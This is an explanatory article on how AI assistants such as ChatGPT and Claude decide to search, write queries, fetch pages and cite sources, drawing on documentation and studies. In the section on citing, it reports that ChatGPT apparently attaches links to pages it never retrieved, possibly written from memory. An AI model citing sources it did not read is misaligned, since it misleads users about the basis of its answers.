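# How AI assistants search, read and summarise web pages, and where the process fails

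## What happens when an assistant looks something up

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer many questions by searching the web and reading some of what they find. Each combines a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, with search and page-reading tools added by its provider. When someone asks for a train time or a council fee, the assistant runs a search, retrieves a page or two, converts them to plain text, trims the text and writes an answer from it, usually with links.

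The tools make up for limits in what a model learns from training. Training gives a model a great deal of factual knowledge, which researchers call parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge goes no further than the training data. TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT in early 2023 had almost no information on events after about September 2021. Parametric knowledge is also hard to correct and hard to trace to a source, as Lewis, Perez and colleagues noted in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). A page that the assistant has just read can be newer than the training data, and the user can open it and check.

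Lewis and colleagues' remedy, retrieval-augmented generation, joined a model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question a retriever picked the closest passages, and the model wrote its answer with those passages as extra input. Swapping in a different copy of Wikipedia updated the information available to the system. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) moved from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to the web, training the language model GPT-3 to operate a text-only browser with Microsoft's Bing as its search engine. They used about 6,000 recordings of people answering questions with the same browser, then human judgements of the model's answers. Judges preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Consumer products followed in 2023. On 7 February Microsoft (2023)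 launched a version of Bing that combined chat with web search and linked to its sources. On 23 March OpenAI showed a plugin that let ChatGPT retrieve information through Bing (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Search became a built-in part of ChatGPT on 31 October 2024, for subscribers at first and from 5 February 2025 for anyone, even without an account, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024). Claude gained web search in March 2025, when ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok already had it (9to5Mac, 2025). It became available on all Claude plans worldwide on 27 May, according to Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* (2025).

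### Tool calls

A language model can only produce text, so it has to use tool calling to open a web page. OpenAI's *Function calling* defines a tool as functionality that the developer describes to the model, with a name and the arguments it takes. It defines a tool call as a special kind of output in which the model names a tool and fills in its arguments, and the tool call output as whatever the tool returns.

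OpenAI's example is a question about the weather in Paris. The model has a description of a tool named get_weather. It emits a call to get_weather with "Paris" as the location, then stops. The developer's program reads the call, looks up the temperature, gets 25 degrees, and sends the model a second request containing the original question, the tool's description, the model's call and the result. The model then writes that it is 25°C in Paris. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

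When an assistant looks something up, this process becomes a loop. After each result, the model can make another call, which the software runs, and this continues until the model produces an answer. Developers run the tools they build themselves, but Anthropic runs web search and page retrieval on its own servers, so a single question can set off several searches before the developer's program receives anything. The number of rounds is capped. If the model reaches the cap before finishing, the servers return the conversation, and the developer has to send it in again for the model to continue. This description comes from developer documentation, and the consumer apps may differ in places. When Claude first gained search, Willison (2025), in *Claude can now search the web*, was surprised to find no details of how it worked.

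Each result is added as text to the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. Providers measure the window in tokens, the units in which a model reads text, each about four characters of English. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* estimates 2,500 tokens for an average 10 kB web page and 125,000 for a research paper in a 500 kB PDF. OpenAI limits the window for web search to 128,000 tokens, even for models with larger windows, so one such paper would nearly fill it. Tool descriptions and old search results also take up room. Under the pricing rules in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, old results count as input again in later turns of the conversation.

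The model has access to a web page only as the text that reached its context window. If a price shows on a visitor's screen but is missing from that text, the model cannot read it. The model can also still draw on its memory after a search. On one standard question set, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. It had either worked from clues in the passages or drawn on the memory stored in its parameters. This helps when the memory is correct, but it also means that an answer given after a search may not be based on what the search found.

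### Searching and opening

An assistant looks things up mainly with two tools. The search tool searches for a query in an index, a search engine's stored record of pages, rather than on the live web. It returns a list of results, each typically with a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short extract of the page.

Anthropic illustrates its search tool with the question of when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model calls the tool with the query "claude shannon birth date". The result contains the title and address of Shannon's Wikipedia article, the date it was last updated, and its content in encrypted form. Anthropic's servers can decrypt the content for the model, but the developer cannot read it. The model then answers from the search result, without opening the page, that Shannon was born on 30 April 1916, and adds a citation that includes up to 150 characters of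 the source. The example shows 6,039 input tokens for one search and a question of a few words. Anthropic expects one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison.

The other tool fetches a page, which means retrieving its content by its address, either live from the site or from a stored copy. Anthropic's fetch tool returns the page's text, its title and the time of retrieval. For security reasons, it accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, either in the user's message or in the results of an earlier search or fetch. The model can't use it to open an address that comes only from its training. Unless the user supplies a link, the search results therefore largely determine which pages the assistant can read.

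OpenAI combines both functions in a single web search tool with three documented actions. The search action sends queries, open_page opens a page, and find_in_page looks for text within a page, like a browser's find command. Only reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, can use open_page and find_in_page.

WebGPT had earlier versions of all three actions, with commands for searching, following a link, finding text in a page and scrolling. It also had a quoting command, which the model used to save passages as it browsed. When the browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from only the question and the saved passages. Nakano and colleagues gave the model a fresh context at each step, so a written summary of its current state was its only record of earlier steps. Current tools have no documented quoting action, and results accumulate in the context as the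 search continues. The model therefore doesn't have to choose its evidence early, but it has to write its answer from a much longer text.

### The steps in order

A lookup is a sequence of steps. The model carries out some of them, and software outside the model carries out the rest.

1. Decide. The model either answers from parametric knowledge or emits a search call. Anthropic describes Claude as searching for things that are recent or liable to change, and as answering directly on established facts. With OpenAI's default setting search is optional too, though a developer can make it compulsory.
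2. Query. The model turns the question, which may be long, vague or dependent on earlier conversation, into search terms.
3. Choose results. The search tool returns its list, and the model picks the pages to open, if any.
4. Fetch. Software retrieves those pages from the sites or from a cache, a store of copies from earlier visits that may be out of date.
5. Parse. Software converts the code of each page into text that the model can read.
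6. Cut down. Software, or sometimes a second and smaller model, shortens the text so that it fits the context window at a reasonable cost.
7. Answer and cite. The model writes a reply from the text in its context and attaches links. The links rarely cover everything it read: OpenAI lets developers request the full list of addresses consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations.
8. Follow up. The user asks something further, and the model either reuses the text it already has or goes back to the first step.

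This order is a simplification. A model that is allowed several searches may repeat the steps from writing a query to cutting down the text many times before it writes its answer, and it may refine later queries based on pages it has already read. But each step can use only what the previous step delivered, so the model cannot summarise a paragraph that the software has already cut.

### An invented example: the second parking permit

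A resident of an invented town asks an assistant what a second parking permit costs. Three documents on the web are relevant. The council's page lists the fee as £84 since April 2026, but that figure is not in the page's code because a script loads it when someone opens the page in a browser. A news article from 2025 gives the fee as £60, which was right at the time. Page 9 of a PDF says that leased cars need a letter from the leasing company, a condition that neither web page mentions. After the first answer, the resident asks, "What if the car is leased?"

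The table shows, for both questions, a run in which every step works. The action and field names come from OpenAI's *Get a model response*, the reference for developers who want to inspect what a model did. The contents, like the town, are fictional.

| Action | What the model supplies | What comes back as text |
|---|---|---|
| search | queries: "second resident parking permit cost" | Titles, addresses and snippets for the council's page, the 2025 news article (with "£60" in its snippet) and the PDF |
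| open_page | url: the council's page | The text of the page, including the fee that the script loads |
| find_in_page | pattern: "second permit"; url: the council's page | The line with the fee, £84 since April 2026 |
| *The assistant answers £84, with a link to the council's page. The resident asks about a leased car.* | | |
| open_page | url: the PDF | The text of the PDF |
| find_in_page | pattern: "leased"; url: the PDF | The sentence on page 9 about the letter |

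The second answer is that the resident will need a letter from the leasing company, with a link to the PDF.

This run could easily go wrong. The £60 is in the context from the first call, in a snippet, and a model that stopped there would have a specific but wrong figure from a real newspaper. Opening the council's page does not guarantee the right fee either. Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, does not support pages that scripts fill in, and a tool with that limit would return the council's page with the price missing. The model would then have a fee only from the news article. In the follow-up, the assistant can connect the word "leased" to the condition only if it goes back for the PDF, since nothing it read for the first question contains that condition.

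The record of such a run contains less than the table suggests. A developer can retrieve the fields that correspond to the first two columns, along with the addresses that a search used as sources. For open_page, the documented fields are the action's type and the address, but not the text that came back. A developer who found that the assistant had answered £60 could confirm from that entry that it had opened the council's page, but could not tell whether the £84 had reached the model.

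## Deciding to search and writing the query

A model with a search tool produces its reply one token at a time, and the first tokens begin either an answer or a search call. No separate program checks what the model knows and decides for it. Training makes one or the other more probable for a given kind of question, and the provider's standing instructions, called the system prompt, change those probabilities further. When the model answers from memory but should have searched, the error is called a search bypass. Users can easily miss it because the reply looks normal apart from the missing links.

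### What sets off a search

Anthropic's list of search triggers includes current prices, so a question about a council's permit fee qualifies. Any explicit request to look something up also qualifies, but greetings, creative writing and questions about a text already in the conversation do not. Developers can make searches more or less frequent through the system prompt. In Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers, the model searches before every reply. ChatGPT normally searches when a question would benefit from current information, and a user can force a search from the tools menu, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*.

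ChatGPT's instructions are more detailed, and outsiders have extracted several of them. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reprints the search instructions for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.3's instructions list nine reasons to search, including prices, unfamiliar names, and legal or medical questions where a mistake could do harm. GPT-4.1 mini's mention arcane regulations and details about a small neighbourhood, which would cover a question about a parking permit. The instructions for o4-mini tell it to search whenever it is even remotely unsure, and to "err on the side of over-browsing".

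To separate the effect of the instructions from the models' own tendencies, Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to all three models, then swapped the instructions. o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3's. GPT-5.3 searched on 140 with its own and 169 with o4-mini's. The instructions mattered, but o4-mini under the stricter ones still searched nearly three times as often as GPT-5.3 under the looser ones. Models from other companies searched more: DeepSeek V4 Flash on 584 prompts, Grok 4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Half of the prompts had triggered a search when people first typed them into ChatGPT, far more than GPT-5.3's 140, so a model may behave differently through the developer interface than in the app.

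More searching did not reliably produce better answers. For the prompts on which a model had searched, Amani and colleagues had it answer again with search switched off, and a second model graded both answers from 1 to 5. Search raised the average grade for factual accuracy from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek. For Claude, which searched most, it fell from 3.41 to 3.29. In a check of 30 answers, the grader's accuracy score was within one point of the human score only 67% of the time, so Claude's small drop means little, while the gains of half a point or more are easier to believe. Answers to the prompts on which models had not searched earned even higher grades. Amani and colleagues take this as a sign that models judge well when memory is enough. That may be right, but the prompts may have been easier, and the study did not rerun them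 with search forced on.

The wording of a question also affects whether an assistant searches. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 400 multiple-choice questions, half about widely known facts and half about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on 1% of the others. But many of the news questions contained a hint such as a year or the word "recent". GPT-5 mini searched 98% of the time with a hint and 82% without one. For Grok the figures were 99% and 77%. An assistant is therefore probably slightly more likely to search when a resident asks what a second parking permit costs "now" than when the resident leaves the word out.

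Mistral Small failed in a different way. It searched on only 20% of the news questions, and on 90 of the 152 where it did not search, it chose the option "not enough information", although it could have searched for the information. When it did search, it answered 38 of 39 correctly. The study is preliminary, as Pathirage and Srijomkwan say. They ran each question once, a coding error made it impossible to count Gemini's searches, and GPT-5 mini never received the instruction, given to the other models, to search only for current or obscure facts.

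### From question to query

Assistants rewrite people's long prompts into shorter queries because search engines work better with short ones. In 171,264 conversations that 613 users donated to Amani and colleagues, nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries the assistants wrote had fewer than 10 to 15. These queries were still longer than the two to four terms people typically type into a search engine.

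The model can take words for its query from the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. Amani and colleagues traced about 80% of the terms in first queries to the earlier conversation and 30% to the latest message, with some overlap. If the user named a town three messages ago, the model can add it to the query. OpenAI says ChatGPT can also use saved memories and a location estimated from the device's internet address, so "good restaurants near me" may become "top restaurants San Francisco", or "good vegan restaurants San Francisco" if the user's memories mention a vegan diet.

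A model can also send several queries, either at once or one after another. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often issued queries in parallel, while Claude wrote one, read the results and wrote the next. Among prompts that led to a search, the average number of queries ranged from 1.8 for Claude to 4.6 for Grok. Parallel queries save time and cover different sides of a question, while sequential queries can use what earlier results contained. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might begin with "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after reading the results, continue with "CHS-114 conference 2025".

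Later queries tend to be narrower. Amani and colleagues had a model score each query from 1 to 5 on how precisely it specifies a time, a place and an entity (a person, organisation or thing), and the scores rose from one round to the next. The same scale helps compare queries for the parking permit in Harnwick, an invented town.

| Query | Time | Place | Entity | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
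| parking permit cost | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fees from any number of towns |
| Harnwick second parking permit cost April 2025 | 4 | 4 | 2 | The 2025 news article with the old £60 fee |
| Harnwick council second resident parking permit current fee | 2 | 4 | 3 | The council's own page |

The first query is bad because it omits the town. The query in the earlier walkthrough, "second resident parking permit cost", also omitted it, and could work only because the search tool had some idea of the user's location. The second query has the highest score for time, but its date is wrong. A model could make this mistake if its training data ended in 2025 and it ignored today's date. The third query is good because it includes the body that sets the fee and specifies the current figure without guessing the year. A model that runs searches in parallel might add "Harnwick resident parking permit terms and conditions",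 which would bring up the PDF with the rule on leased cars before the user asks about it.

Developers can also narrow a search by site. OpenAI's tool accepts a list of up to 100 domains to search or 100 to exclude, and Anthropic's tool accepts similar lists, in which an entry can be as narrow as one section of a site. Limiting the permit search to the council's domain would remove the outdated news article, but it would also remove the right answer if a contractor handled the council's permits on a different website.

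### *Look It Up*: four models and 1,071 questions

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) is the most detailed test of both the decision to search and the query. Its August 2026 revision covers GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had its provider's own search tool, could search at most twice per question, and was not encouraged to search.

The first of two question sets has 783 questions about facts tied to a date before the models' training data ended, so a model could in principle answer from memory. The second has 288 questions from the first set, rewritten in the present tense. For example, "Who was the CEO of Company X in 2021?" becomes "Who is the current CEO of Company X?" Kale kept a rewritten question only if its answer had changed after training ended. An answer counted as right only if it exactly matched the reference or a listed variant.

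| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, search on | Fresh facts, search on | Fresh questions on which it searched | Fresh facts, Google pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 91.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 93.9% | 88.1% |

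Search helped all four models on the older facts, especially the small ones. Questions about these facts are classed as "answerable from memory" because of the facts' dates, but a given model may not have learned them. Haiku could answer barely two in five without searching. On the fresh questions, the models searched between 87.5% and 93.9% of the time, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong. Kale's abstract puts accuracy on these questions below 70%, but GPT-5 reached 71.4%.

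The models tended to skip searches on questions they could answer from memory. Haiku answered 102 of the older questions without searching and got 78.6% of them right. On the 681 for which it searched, it would have got only 36% right from memory, judging by the run with search off. Searching corrected 295 of its wrong answers on those questions, left 143 wrong and made 33 right answers wrong. The equivalent counts for the other models do not fit the paper's own accuracy figures. GPT-5's counts imply 418 wrong answers without search, but its accuracy of 75.5% implies about 192. The large gains from search hold despite this mismatch, but differences of a few points between the models may not.

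#### Why the second search looks harmful

Accuracy fell as the number of searches rose.

| Model | Older facts: no search | One search | Two searches | Fresh facts: one search | Two searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 94.3% | 85.7% | 65.2% | 83.8% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | 77.7% | 35.1% | 66.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 85.2% | 71.2% | 81.1% | 69.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1% | 84.3% | 52.2% | 76.1% | 26.6% |

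The lower scores after a second search don't show that searching again makes answers worse. The models chose when to search again, presumably mostly when the first results had not settled the question, which happens more often with hard questions. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly after one search, then searches again for the other 20 and gets 5 right. The two-search group scores 25%, even though the second search raised the total from 80 to 85. Haiku's 12.5% is also based on only eight questions, of which it got one right.

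A fairer test gives the same questions to the same model under different search limits. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) did this with OpenAI's o4-mini, raising the limit from zero searches to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search, peaked at around seven and then stayed roughly level. The standard set-up searched a copy of Wikipedia, which is tidier than the web, so second searches on the web might still do some harm.

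#### Stated confidence

Kale also had the models attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer on the older facts. The expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and the share that were right, so 0 is perfect. With search on, this error rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.14 to 0.26 for Haiku, from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Sonnet. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), also worsened, for example from 0.16 to 0.41 for Sonnet.

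In Kale's results, the models' stated confidence is a poorer guide to whether an answer is right once search is on. Kale concludes that search makes the models overconfident, but overconfidence alone can't explain the scores. The most overconfident model possible would always give a confidence of 1. If it got 86.8% of answers right, as Sonnet did, it would score 0.132 on both measures, much better than Sonnet's 0.21 and 0.41. All four models have worse Brier scores than they would get by always giving a confidence of 1, so they must also have given low confidence to some right answers, unless Kale calculated the scores on a harder subset of the questions. Users can safely conclude only that a model's claim to be 95% sure deserves less weight after a search than without one, and that the model could be either too confident or not confident enough.

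#### Where the failures began

Two annotators reviewed samples of cases in which a model had searched and still answered wrongly, and assigned each to one of three causes. In a query failure, the query left out something essential. In a source failure, the query was sound but the results were outdated, unreliable or insufficient. In the third group, which Kale calls evidence integration, the search returned the right information but the model misused it.

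On the older facts, queries caused 49.8% to 59.9% of the failures depending on the model, sources caused 23.0% to 39.5%, and misused evidence caused 10.7% to 17.1%. On the fresh facts, queries caused 39.4% to 44.6%, sources 40.1% to 47.9%, and misused evidence 10.8% to 16.2%. The fresh-fact ranges leave out GPT-5, whose shares add up to more than 100%.

In one of Kale's examples, a model was asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016, and it searched for "OKF CEO". Because the query left out the year, the search returned a page about the foundation today, and the model answered Renata Avila instead of Pavel Richter. The permit query without a town fails in the same way.

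The annotators agreed well with each other, but they attributed each wrong answer to the earliest failure that was enough to explain it. A case with both a poor query and a careless reading of the results therefore counts as a query failure. This rule makes sense for diagnosis, though it probably makes the reading of results look more reliable than it is.

#### The comparison with Google

The last column of the accuracy table comes from a simple pipeline that Kale built as a reference point. For every fresh question, it runs a Google search, takes the titles and snippets of the top two results, and has the model summarise them and then answer from that summary. With this pipeline, the four models scored between 85.3% and 90.9%, about 19 to 25 points higher than with their built-in search.

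These results don't isolate the quality of the built-in search engines, because the two set-ups also differ in other ways. The pipeline always searches, while the models skipped the search on 6% to 12.5% of the fresh questions and got all of those wrong. If the models had searched on those too, and done as well on them as on the rest, GPT-5 mini would have reached about 78%, closing half of its gap, but gaps of 13 to 19 points would remain for the other three. The pipeline also passes on a short summary of two results, while a built-in search returns more text for the model to sort through.

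The choice of questions matters more, because Kale designed both sets so that a standard web search would have the answer among its top one or two results, the only results the pipeline reads. Two Google snippets would rarely be enough for a question like the one about leased cars, where the answer is on page nine of a PDF. Kale describes the comparison as one between two whole configurations, not a controlled test of search quality. It does show that on easy, current questions, models that handle search themselves miss answers that a fixed routine finds. Kale also recommends external tools over built-in search for live data in general, but this set of questions is too narrow to support that.

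### Needless searching

The opposite error to a search bypass is a search that could not have improved the answer. Searches cost little money (about one cent per question in Kale's runs), but an unnecessary one takes time, uses room in the context window, and can return irrelevant text that misleads the model.

Xie and colleagues measured the effect of search using 1,188 questions, half of which have no good answer because, for example, they ask about the future. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the other half, where the right response is to say that the question can't be answered, success fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Search also doubled the number of tokens used per correct response. The models handled unanswerable questions well when the search results contained only statements that the answer was unknown, but people seldom publish such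 statements.

Xie and colleagues trace part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. The reward often depends only on the final answer, so a model gets the same reward whether it searches once or ten times. Changing the instructions helped somewhat. Across six models, telling the model that it may decline to answer raised average success on the unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 60.2%, and adding worked examples raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases. The researchers think a proper fix may require changes to training.

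Several groups are trying to improve how models decide when to search. Qian and colleagues (2025), cited by Pathirage and Srijomkwan, treated the overuse of tools as a lack of self-knowledge and trained agents to reduce it. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) addresses the opposite habit, searching too little, in small models and aims to turn them into effective search agents. *Search From the Start* (November 2026) inserts searches into the documents from which a model first learns language, so that searching is part of its basic training and not a skill added at the end. Researchers usually test such methods in their own settings, as Pathirage and Srijomkwan observe, and rarely check the search decisions of commercial products.

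## What the search returns and which sources the assistant chooses

A search result includes a title, address and snippet, and may also include a date or several passages from the page. The model often writes its answer from the snippets alone, without opening any of the pages.

### What three providers return

The amount of text that comes with each result depends on the provider. For *How AI Search Grounding Actually Works*, the search-marketing firm Dejan sent the query "best ai seo agency 2026" to models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day and inspected the raw search data.

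| Model | Pages received | Pages cited | Text that came with each page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | 7 | Page content, with the address hidden behind a redirect |
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 2 | Passages totalling up to 100 or 200 words |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 9 | Encrypted text, about 3,200 to 4,800 bytes |

Google returns only the pages that support a sentence in the answer, so its equal numbers don't mean that Gemini used everything it found. OpenAI's extracts joined the passages most relevant to the query, with a limit of 200 words for ordinary pages and 100 for news. One query isn't enough to establish typical numbers.

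### Where ChatGPT's results come from

In its fast mode, the ChatGPT app seems to work with much less text than this. The evidence comes mainly from *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) by RESONEO, a search-marketing consultancy with a commercial interest in how assistants choose sources. Its co-founder, Olivier de Segonzac, disclosed his role when he summarised the work in Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT's retrieval stack*. RESONEO had to study this part of ChatGPT from the outside, because OpenAI does not document it and speaks publicly only of "third-party search providers".

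In July 2026 RESONEO collected 1,249 ChatGPT answers that involved retrieval. ChatGPT wrote 682 of them in instant mode and 567 in thinking mode, where the model reasons before it answers. Just under 500 came from free accounts and the rest from paid ones. A browser extension recorded the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to the browser, including fields that never appear on screen. RESONEO ran identical prompts on each type of account, which helped it separate the effect of the subscription from that of the mode. It chose prompts to cover themes such as news, shopping, health and local businesses, so its averages don't represent typical use.

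Until 21 July, each result had a field that named its origin. Results labelled "labrador" came from OpenAI's own index. A contractor's software had copied those labelled "bright" or "oxylabs" from Google's results pages. To check this, RESONEO reran ChatGPT's queries on Google and Bing. A third of the "bright" addresses appeared on Google's first page, against one in twenty on Bing. A third is not overwhelming, but where an address did appear on Google, nine titles in ten matched exactly, including where Google had cut them off. Bing is an unlikely source for the "labrador" results, since only 1.5% of their addresses appeared in Bing's top 20 for the same queries.

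In July the mode largely determined which of the two supplied the results.

| Type of question | Free account, instant mode: share from OpenAI's index | Thinking mode: share from Google |
|---|---|---|
| Stable facts | 99.9% | 99% |
| Local businesses | 100% | 95% |
| Products | 97.6% | 99% |
| Live information, such as last night's score | 52.6% | 96% |

RESONEO worked out these shares from the length of the snippets. In the paid thinking answers that still had the label, Google's share was lower, at about 75%, and RESONEO does not explain why. The median free instant answer drew on one query and 11 pages, compared with six queries and 100 pages for the median paid thinking answer.

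A separate test in *What can we learn from ChatGPT Search Sources*, by chrisgreenseo, supports the broad picture. It ran 1,000 prompts about ten times each, and OpenAI's own index was the main source in 88.1% of 9,946 runs. The main source changed between runs for 11.6% of the prompts, and the addresses then overlapped much less (0.149, against 0.273 when the source stayed the same). All the captures went through one scraping service, so they may not match what logged-in users get.

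The source of search results also varies between accounts. In *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources*, Mohanadasan compared three. A free account in Italy received all its results from OpenAI's index, a paid one in the United Arab Emirates received 558 of 595 through "bright", and one in Germany received some labelled "bing", a label RESONEO never saw on its own accounts. Mohanadasan had earlier described OpenAI's index as open only to licensed publishers, but withdrew that claim after seeing small Italian sites in it.

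### The fixed snippet

RESONEO found that the snippet in OpenAI's index is about 200 characters from the start of the page and stays the same whatever the user asked. A conventional search engine usually picks the part of the page that matches the query. RESONEO fetched 534 pages that ChatGPT had cited and compared them with their snippets. Of the 463 pages with a main heading, 387 had that heading in the snippet. A heading of median length leaves about 146 characters, some of which can be taken up by a category label, a date or an image description. One snippet consisted entirely of a table of contents. Snippets can also be out of date, because they come from an earlier visit by OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages for the index.

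In the invented parking permit example, the snippet for the council's page might contain the heading "Resident parking permits" and a sentence about who can apply, but not a fee listed further down the page. The 2025 news article might well mention the £60 in its first sentence. If it arrived as a news result, it would also come with more text, because news from OpenAI's index has a summary of about 1,100 characters. RESONEO could not find these summaries word for word anywhere on the web and concludes that software writes them. A model working in instant mode could therefore see only the outdated fee.

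Peec AI, another company that has investigated ChatGPT's search, agrees that OpenAI has its own index but says the index stores full page content. RESONEO says the index stores snippets and that ChatGPT keeps full copies of pages separately. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since an index could hold a whole page and still pass only 200 characters to the model. Dejan received longer extracts from OpenAI that were chosen to fit the query, which is some evidence that the index holds full page content.

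They also show that the developer interface is not a reliable stand-in for the app. RESONEO sent identical prompts to both and compared the brands named in the answers on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). Scores were 0.23 to 0.27 between the app and the developer interface, 0.32 to 0.39 among versions of the developer interface, and 0.25 to 0.37 among modes of the app. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes research with a similar result, in which the developer interface matched the sites ChatGPT cited more often than it matched the exact pages.

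### Ranking, opening and citing

Scraped results initially follow Google's ranking. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how its own index ranks pages. Mohanadasan, in *How ChatGPT Actually Picks Sources*, found no ranking score in about 1,240 source records from ChatGPT's network traffic, presumably because the ranking happens on OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT conversations contain a hidden message named "sources_and_filters_prompt", but its text never reaches the browser.

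ChatGPT seems to prefer official sources. In 30 conversations, Mohanadasan found 17 cases in which it had added the word "official" to a query about a fact. Its saved reasoning for a comparison of software prices shows that it looked first for each company's own pricing page. When the prices did not appear in the text, it inferred that scripts might be loading them and turned to third-party sites such as the review site G2.

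ChatGPT rarely opens a page. Search Engine Land reports that it opened none in 93% of instant answers. The full study implies a higher figure, since it counts only two answers outside thinking mode in which the model opened a page. In thinking mode, the model opened at least one page in 174 of 567 answers. It mostly opened regulatory texts, official pages and other primary sources, often deep within a site.

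Across the study, ChatGPT listed 61,332 pages in the side panel of its answers, counting a page once for each answer in which it appeared. It attached 7,616 of them to a citation in the text and opened 759. Among the results that allowed a fair count, ChatGPT cited 326 of 440 opened pages (74%) and 4,303 of 57,853 unopened ones (7%). RESONEO left out the other opened pages because it could detect them only through their citations, so including them would have inflated the rate for opened pages.

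The figures don't show that opening a page causes the citation, although RESONEO sums them up as "What gets opened gets cited". The model presumably opens the pages that already look most useful, and it might have cited many of them anyway. The rates also mix two modes, and thinking mode retrieves so many pages that most have little chance of being cited. The raw counts are more useful. The model hadn't opened 4,303 of the 4,629 cited pages in this comparison, about 93%, so it knew most of the pages it cited only from a short extract.

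Some patterns remain unexplained. ChatGPT retrieved pages from arXiv, a repository of research papers, more than 2,600 times, but cited them only ten times and never opened one. In instant mode, excluding YouTube, Reddit and arXiv, it cited 14.9% of the results that had no snippet and only 8.2% of those with one. Also in instant mode, 85% of citations linked to addresses that were not in the search results. Some came from maps and product cards, which include their own links, and RESONEO suspects that the model wrote others from memory, mostly the home pages of well-known brands. If that is right, a link under an answer does not prove that the assistant retrieved the page.

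### The changes of August 2026

RESONEO replayed its prompts in August and found that parts of its July description were already out of date. The share of instant answers on free accounts that involved reasoning had risen from 0.6% to 96.7%. Free users could now also press a Think button, which raised the average number of pages retrieved from 15.1 to 35.3. Paid Thinking at medium effort retrieved a similar number, 33.9, but from a different mix of sources. Free Think took 74.7% of its results from OpenAI's index, 22.2% from a scraped news channel and 3.1% from ordinary Google results. Paid Thinking took 75.3% from scraped Google results and 24.7% from OpenAI's index. A free user and a paid user could therefore ask the same question and get answers based on largely different pages.

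Paid Thinking also searched less widely than before. At medium effort, the average number of queries fell from 3.56 to 1.90 and the number of pages from 47.2 to 33.9. A larger share of queries used the "site:" operator, which limits a search to one website. In August it appeared in 3.5% of free instant queries, 10.8% of free Think queries and 58.1% of paid Thinking queries at high effort.

Two companies that track brands in AI answers, Searchable and Promptwatch, also recorded a jump in "site:" searches on 8 August. Searchable's *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* (2026) reports that the share of these searches rose from 0.2% to 18%. Promptwatch's figures, relayed by Willison (2026) in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, show a rise from under 0.5% to 16–17%. Two days before the jump, OpenAI had announced only that it was making a model "more reliable with facts" for paying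 users.

Searchable also found that ChatGPT listed 22.5 pages per answer after the change, up from 11.6 on the same prompts. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the fall RESONEO saw, because RESONEO measured paid Thinking, while Searchable relied mostly on outside services that scrape ChatGPT. Searchable can't tell whether ChatGPT read more pages or only listed more of the pages it had always read.

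The model has to choose a website before it can run a "site:" search, which covers only that site. In 91% of the answers with such a search, the model ran a broad query first, so it may have found the site in those results. In the other 8.9%, it started with a "site:" search, so the site must have come from the question or from memory.

Access to a site can also change suddenly. Around 14 August, Reddit's share of ChatGPT answers in Searchable's data fell from 12.6% to 1.7% within about two days. The model's requests for Reddit fell by 25%, while the number of Reddit pages it read fell by 87%. Searchable concludes that ChatGPT lost access to Reddit rather than ranking it lower. Willison looked for a new instruction against Reddit and found none.

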